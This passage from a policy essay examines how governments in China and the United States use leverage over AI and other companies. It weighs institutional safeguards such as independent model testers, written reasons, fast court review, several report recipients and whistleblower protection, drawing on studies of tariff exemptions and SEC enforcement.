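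To test whether police AI reduced unrest, the economists compared how places responded to weather that encouraged it. Directly comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. One standard deviation more police AI weakened this weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Weather that would normally bring eight extra incidents to a prefecture would bring about six to one with that much more AI. AI combined with high-resolution cameras had a larger effect, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

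AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that well-run local governments don't explain the result. However, in two of its four versions, the main estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard.

Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is some of the first real evidence for the worry that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people. But a police force that hires fewer patrol officers still depends heavily on human cooperation.

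The companies benefited too. After its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts came from other agencies in similar places, roughly triple the usual likelihood. The economists found no sign that competitors without contracts produced less.

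Police contracts probably helped because they came with data as well as money. One contract required a system covering at least 30 million people, and few private customers could offer that many faces to learn from. Favouritism could also explain the gains, so the economists compared police contracts with other government contracts awarded after unrest. Police contracts led to nearly ten more products than the others. After adjusting for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to about four and could have been due to chance. The economists think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, and they still found a clear difference of about four when they used unrest predicted from the weather.

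The study has other limits. It counts software products without measuring their quality, and it infers political motives from timing. It also relies on news reports of unrest in a country with censorship, although the economists got similar results for more and less sensitive kinds. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

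The numbers are weak evidence about frontier developers. Street-camera footage is ideal for training facial recognition but less useful for a chatbot. Censorship might even hold language models back, since they learn from text that officials want to restrict. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) treats surveillance and censorship as both a source of data for AI companies and an obstacle to research. The balance could be quite different for a company whose model writes about history than for one whose model recognises faces.

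### The defence of the Chinese system

Defenders can point out that the Chinese government acts quickly. In 2023, it turned its draft generative AI rules into final ones in three months, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). Two weeks before the rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps, citing tighter government regulation. The US Congress was still debating a general law on frontier AI in late 2026. China also resolved its competition case over Alibaba's exclusivity demands in under four months, while American and European cases often take years.

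Fast government action is valuable when an AI model is dangerous, but Chinese officials can act fast partly because no one can make them wait. Regulators quickly stopped Alibaba from pressuring merchants, but they had earlier moved just as quickly to halt Ant Group's share sale after its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, criticised them.

Controls on harmful uses have a similar problem. The 2023 measures prohibit discrimination and violations of privacy, which many democracies would also like to prevent, but they also prohibit content that damages "the nation's image" or calls for overturning the socialist system. The CAC judges compliance with all of these rules through the same filing. A company can't accept the privacy protection and refuse the political censorship, and users have no election in which to vote for one without the other.

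The system has not prevented Chinese companies from building some of the world's best models. But the travel restrictions could do more damage over time, because ambitious young engineers may leave before they become important enough to need permission.

The US government has used tools similar to China's. In June 2025 it took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese buyer, and in 2026 it used export controls on Anthropic. But an American company can challenge such measures before judges whom the president can't fire, and journalists and opposition politicians can attack them in public. China's experience therefore doesn't show that an American president would use these tools in the same way.

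A lawsuit can also bring out officials' internal records, as Anthropic's did in the Pentagon case. No court has made Chinese officials produce such records on Ant, so outsiders still have to judge the officials' motives largely from the fact that Ant's share sale was cancelled ten days after a speech by Jack Ma.

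## Which institutional conditions make leverage accountable

The United States and China have used similar tools on companies, so whether leverage is accountable depends less on the tool than on the limits on the officials who use it. Some of the best evidence on these limits comes from fields outside AI in which officials decided thousands of similar cases and researchers could compare the companies that won with those that lost.

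### Donations and tariff exemptions

In 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, which eventually covered about $550 billion of imports a year. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative, which answers to the president, to exempt a product. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the office favoured the president's supporters.

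The study covered 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6%. It measured each company's spending on lobbying and the donations from its political action committee, a fund that collects money from staff and gives it to candidates. The figures came from the 2016 election, before the tariffs were announced, so the companies could hardly have been spending to win exemptions from them.

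Companies that donated one standard deviation more to Republicans were 3.9 percentage points more likely to win approval, while those that donated one standard deviation more to Democrats were 3.4 points less likely. A company with the average 14.6% chance of approval would therefore have a chance of about 18.5% in the first case and about 11% in the second.

The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most worrying result, because it is hard to see why an old donation to the other party would make an application less deserving. Lobbying, by contrast, can help a company innocently, since lobbyists give officials useful facts.

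Companies that donated to Republicans might differ from others in ways that affect their applications. The donation results held up when the economists left out strongly Republican states or the industries that gave Republicans the most, and when they accounted for the number of jobs at stake. The effect of lobbying became statistically unclear in several of these tests. The office also gave weight to its published criteria. The economists estimate that it would have approved 928 applications without political influence, instead of 1,022. Their study covers one administration and can't show what individual officials were thinking.

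The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption process for steel and aluminium tariffs. It posted applications publicly and invited comments, and the department's internal watchdog, the inspector general, oversaw the process. Across 14,671 applications, donations and lobbying made no clear difference to approval. This comparison is encouraging but rough. Commerce approved almost 89% of the applications, which left less room for favouritism, and the study can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the inspector general.

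Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found favouritism at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets and which Congress designed to be independent. According to the International Business Times, Correia examined more than 7,300 cases from 1996 to 2006 in which companies corrected their published accounts, which often leads to SEC action. Companies that increased their political donations by $1 million over five years halved their chance of prosecution. Donations to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC worked best. Correia suggests that the agency feared trouble from these companies' allies in Congress, including cuts to its budget.

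*Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found a different pattern in the SEC's routine reviews of company filings. Politically connected companies received more reviews, which covered more issues and involved more senior staff. A fully captured agency would presumably have left them alone. Both findings could be right if SEC staff examined connected companies properly but hesitated to prosecute them.

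Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* used almost two decades of SEC investigations and found that politically active companies raised their lobbying spending by about 32% when they came under investigation. So government leverage can bring companies and politicians into closer contact even if no official asks for anything.

### Amodei's and Rasser's proposals

On 10 June 2026, two days before the export order against his company, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks:

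1. cyberattacks
2. biological weapons
3. loss of control over AI systems
4. automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only for these four risks, and with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

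Limiting the grounds would stop officials from blocking a model because they disliked its politics or because its developer refused a contract. It would not have prevented the June order, since officials said they were worried about cyberattacks. The outside test might have prevented it, because officials would have needed an independent assessment that Fable 5 was too dangerous and might well have failed to get one. The weak point is that Amodei's essay doesn't specify the protective measures.

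Amodei's critics suspect another motive. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay by opponents of licensing, quotes David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is using fear to capture its regulators. But the essay also treats the June order as far worse than formal licensing, and asks Congress for clear standards, open procedures and civilian control. People who disagree about how strict the rules should be can still agree that officials should have to follow rules.

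*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes turning CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into an agency with its own statute and protected funding. The agency would review models for 30 days before release, mostly while developers were doing their own safety tests. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and issued a written decision within 30 days. Companies could challenge the result in court.

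The agency would match its response to the problem:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what someone could do with the model | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards people can bypass | Temporary restrictions and controlled access while the developer fixes the safeguards |
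| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and referral to other agencies |

Seventy-two hours is very little time to examine a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would only need to check one specific claim, using results it already had from the earlier review. That seems feasible with enough experts, but CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

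A bigger problem with the timetable is that the agency could wrongly find an acute threat and keep a model off the market for a month before giving its full reasons. That is longer than the 18 days Fable 5 was offline.

### A statute with published criteria

A clear statute limits what officials can credibly threaten, which makes it easier for a company to refuse unrelated demands, such as to stop criticising the president. Anthropic had no such clarity in June, when the Commerce Department relied on export provisions that were poorly suited to remote use of a model.

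Published criteria are not enough, though. The trade office had them, and donations still seem to have affected its decisions. Vague criteria are even easier to abuse. Senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Until courts have ruled on what counts as reasonable, a hostile secretary could claim that almost any precaution fell short.

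A clear statute also strengthens the government, because a sanction with a firm legal basis is more likely to survive in court. That is desirable if the criteria are good, but criteria go out of date. California's reporting law, for example, missed OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Amodei draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's safety policy, warning that minor requirements can end up taking 95% of compliance effort. Congress could reduce this problem by setting the grounds for blocking a model in statute and letting an agency update the tests after public comment.

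### Keeping safety reports away from enforcers

A confidential safety report gives officials leverage when the people who read it can also punish the company. The company risks much less by reporting a flaw if those readers have no power over contracts, licences or prosecutions and can't freely pass the report to officials who do.

Since 1976, American aviation has had one agency collect safety reports and another enforce the rules. The FAA wanted pilots to report near misses, but many pilots would not have trusted an agency that could take away their licences. NASA therefore collects the reports, removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA generally can't use a report to penalise the pilot who sent it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Anonymity would work less well for AI because there are so few frontier developers that officials could often guess which one had sent a report.

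The US government has instead put AI testing close to enforcement. CAISI is in the same department as the export-control bureau, and the FTC's chair helps lead the task force seeking incident reports.

If testing is separated from enforcement, testers might find a serious danger and have no power to stop it. They would need to be able to report it to the enforcers, but the law could limit these reports to serious risks that the company hasn't fixed and require the testers to send the company a copy. It could also bar the Pentagon from using the reports in contract negotiations.

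### Independence from the president

If a president can fire whoever decides on sanctions, a company that angers the president has more reason to expect to be sanctioned. Rasser therefore wants fixed, staggered terms for his agency's leaders. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the leaders of any agency with the power to block AI models, and Rasser doesn't address this.

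Congress could also secure some independence from the president by forbidding the agency to block a model unless an accredited outside evaluator had found a serious risk. A president could still fire the agency's head but would find it harder to dictate the evaluator's finding. Or Congress could assign the testing to a body that answers to Congress, as the GAO does, provided that body only reported its results and left the orders to the executive.

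Independence makes officials harder for voters to remove, which was Chief Justice Roberts's objection to it. Correia's results also suggest that an agency protected from the president may still give in to members of Congress. Rasser wants Congress to fund his agency so that it doesn't depend on industry fees, but annual budgets would expose it to the pressure Correia describes. Funding it for several years at a time would reduce that exposure.

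### More than one recipient

An official who alone knows about a flaw can offer to overlook it or threaten to exaggerate it. Both are riskier for the official if somebody else has the same report. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress to set minimum federal standards and let states go further. This approach could keep state reporting laws in force.

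Legislatures are especially useful recipients of AI safety reports because they can change the law and usually include the president's opponents. But briefing a few legislators may achieve little. After 2001, President George W. Bush's administration told a handful of members of Congress about its warrantless wiretapping. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, wrote to the vice president that he couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. The programme stayed secret until the press revealed it in 2005. Legislators who receive AI safety reports will need expert staff with security clearances and some way to act on what they learn.

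Every additional recipient could also leak. If five recipients each had a 2% chance of leaking a report (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would leak it would be nearly 10%. It would be safer to give technical details only to the testers and send everyone else a summary of how serious the flaw is and whether the company has fixed it.

### Written reasons and fast court review

When officials have to write down their reasons, the company can answer them and a judge can check whether they are genuine. In his Pentagon memo, Emil Michael complained about Anthropic's dealings with the press, and that complaint helped Judge Lin conclude that officials were retaliating. The tariff exemptions illustrate the risk when reasons are not fully recorded. Public Citizen quotes the GAO's finding that the trade office had not fully documented how it made decisions and had inconsistent case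 files.

Review also has to be fast. Suppose an order costs a developer $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days. If the order lapsed after five days unless a judge approved it, the developer would lose at most $100 million from an unjustified order. Because the government would have to go to court, the company would no longer have to choose between suing officials and staying on good terms with them. Congress would also have to end the exemption that limits judicial review of export controls.

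The main drawback is that judges may know little about AI and could suspend an order that was protecting people. Officials will also learn to write better memos, and the next one with a grudge may leave out the insults. Written reasons are therefore less likely to expose abuse when the official is careful.

### Equal treatment of companies

If officials must treat similar models alike, they can't punish a critic without also punishing any friendly company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic found that several competitors' models could do the work that had alarmed officials in June. Under an equal-treatment rule, Commerce would have had to restrict those models too or explain what made Fable 5 different. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials have favourites. The rule would help honest officials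 dispel some of it by letting them show that they treated every company alike.

However, the tariff exemptions already had a rule of this kind. When the trade office exempted a product, every company that imported it benefited. Officials could still favour donors, presumably because companies often import different products. Frontier models also differ, so an official can usually find a difference to cite when favouring one developer. Testers could make this harder by running the same tests on all comparable models and showing every developer the results.

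A rigid rule would be dangerous because the same flaw can matter more in a more capable model. Officials might also apply one bad decision to the whole industry.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

Graded remedies allow smaller sanctions for minor flaws, so a company has less to lose, but officials are more likely to use them. If a company faces a 5% chance of a $500 million shutdown, its expected loss is $25 million, the same as with a 50% chance of a $50 million restriction. Graded remedies therefore may not reduce the government's leverage. Their advantage is that they tie that leverage to a particular problem. A company told to patch a jailbreak knows what to do, whereas one facing a shutdown may offer whatever it thinks officials want.

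Officials also have to use the smaller remedies in time, which bank examiners failed to do with Silicon Valley Bank. Rasser's deadlines would help prevent such delays.

Officials can hide small penalties more easily than large ones. A worldwide shutdown would make the news, but few people would notice if officials made one disfavoured company keep extra logs for years. Restrictions of every size should therefore expire unless officials can justify renewing them.

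### Protection for people who report misuse

Officials who want to misuse safety information usually need help from colleagues, and each colleague who might report them makes misuse riskier. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and later gave it to congressional investigators. Congress eventually made it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. IRS staff who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general.

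Congress could pass a similar rule for people who handle AI companies' safety reports. It could also protect company employees who reveal an improper demand from an official. California's SB 53 protects staff who report dangers at a developer, but it was not written with abusive officials in mind. Secrecy rules would need an exception so that people could report such a demand to a judge, an inspector general or a congressional committee without committing a crime.

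Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and some will contain details that could help attackers. Sending complaints first to people with security clearances would limit the harm.

### The companies' own plan

The largest AI companies have been developing a private alternative. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The new body will reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic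 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

Two weeks later those three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee on each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises. By October, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, were describing a national structure in which the companies would police themselves and potentially each other.

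A private standards body would have some advantages. It couldn't cancel a Pentagon contract or ban exports, so companies would risk less by telling it about their flaws. A president couldn't simply fire its director, and it could afford to hire excellent engineers.

Large companies could use an industry standards body against smaller ones. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, reportedly advised Trump against creating the body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both have commercial reasons to object, but the danger is real if three companies write the tests that everyone else must pass.

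The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look better than it is. The law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and reviews its disciplinary decisions. A voluntary AI body would have neither mandatory membership nor government oversight unless Congress provided them. ARI and its allies want audits to be mandatory and independent for much the same reason.

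Self-governance would not end government leverage either. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. VandeHei and Allen report that the White House task force later told companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional". The companies could end up under voluntary rules, with the president deciding informally when they have broken them.

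Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. That could spread some of the company's wealth, but it would also give the government a financial interest in OpenAI beating its competitors, which would make it harder to treat all developers equally.

### Secrecy and speed in an emergency

There are good reasons to let officials act first and explain later, as Rasser proposes. An official who learns that a model is helping people attack power stations can't wait for a hearing, and publishing the reasons immediately might teach more people how to carry out such attacks. These reasons justify delaying an explanation, but not withholding it permanently.

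The flaw may need to stay secret, perhaps for years if it affects encryption that banks and phones rely on. But officials can usually reveal that an order exists, which law they used and when it expires. They can also show the full evidence to a judge in private. It is much harder to justify keeping the White House's framework for reviewing models unpublished, since an official implied that it wasn't classified.

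Officials could also call everything an emergency. Congress could make that label less useful to them by allowing only one short emergency order for each problem and requiring a judge to approve any extension.

### Captured or unaccountable evaluators

Outside evaluators may go easy on developers who pay them. Rasser wants several accredited evaluators to compete. Competition could make this problem worse if developers chose their own evaluator, because they might pick the most lenient one.

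An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that factories met the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and had their work randomly checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to file such false reports, and the factories they audited polluted less. Congress could pay and assign AI evaluators in the same way, although a judgement about a model's dangers is much harder to check than a pollution reading.

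An honest evaluator can still be too cautious, and patients lose out if it delays a model that would have helped find a treatment. Rasser proposes that the GAO review the agency and that the agency's powers expire unless Congress renews them. This would give elected politicians some control, but the renewal deadline would also give companies an occasion to lobby for weaker rules.

### When the executive ignores the rules

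An executive determined to abuse its leverage can ignore published criteria, invent reasons, favour friends and order a shutdown when a patch would be enough. It can also remove the people who are supposed to object. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

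Publicity may not stop this kind of abuse either, since it helps only if somebody outside the administration can act on it. When the trade office approved an exemption for a company whose donations leaned less towards Republicans, the company's share price rose by about 2% over five days. Share prices didn't rise this way for companies whose donations leaned more Republican, apparently because investors had expected their approval. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists conclude that federal institutions do not prevent an administration from using exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents.

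Having several recipients is therefore one of the conditions most likely to survive, as long as developers send their reports directly to all of them. A state attorney general who already has a report doesn't need the president's permission to read it or to sue. A congressional committee led by the other party can hold hearings. If the reports went through a federal agency first, its head could stop forwarding them.

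Fast court review also helps while the executive still obeys judges, as it did when Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic. Protection for people who report misuse is less reliable, because officials can punish them long before a court intervenes. But people sometimes refuse to take part even without much protection, as Walters did.

The best way to keep safety reports from enforcers is never to give them to the executive branch. A rule separating two offices in the same department is weak if one person can give orders to both. In 2025 the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials despite the tax-secrecy rules Congress had adopted after Nixon, and judges disagreed about whether this was legal. An outside tester could instead keep the details of a model's flaws to itself and tell the government only whether the model had passed. Officials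 would then know less in an emergency, so this suits minor flaws better than severe ones.

Clear criteria and equal-treatment rules can still help indirectly by making it easier for judges, employees and business partners to recognise an illegal order. But a business partner that recognises one may still comply to protect its government contracts, as Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic showed. Congress could let companies recover damages from the government when officials illegally pressure their customers, which would repay some of the losses that a court order comes too late to prevent.
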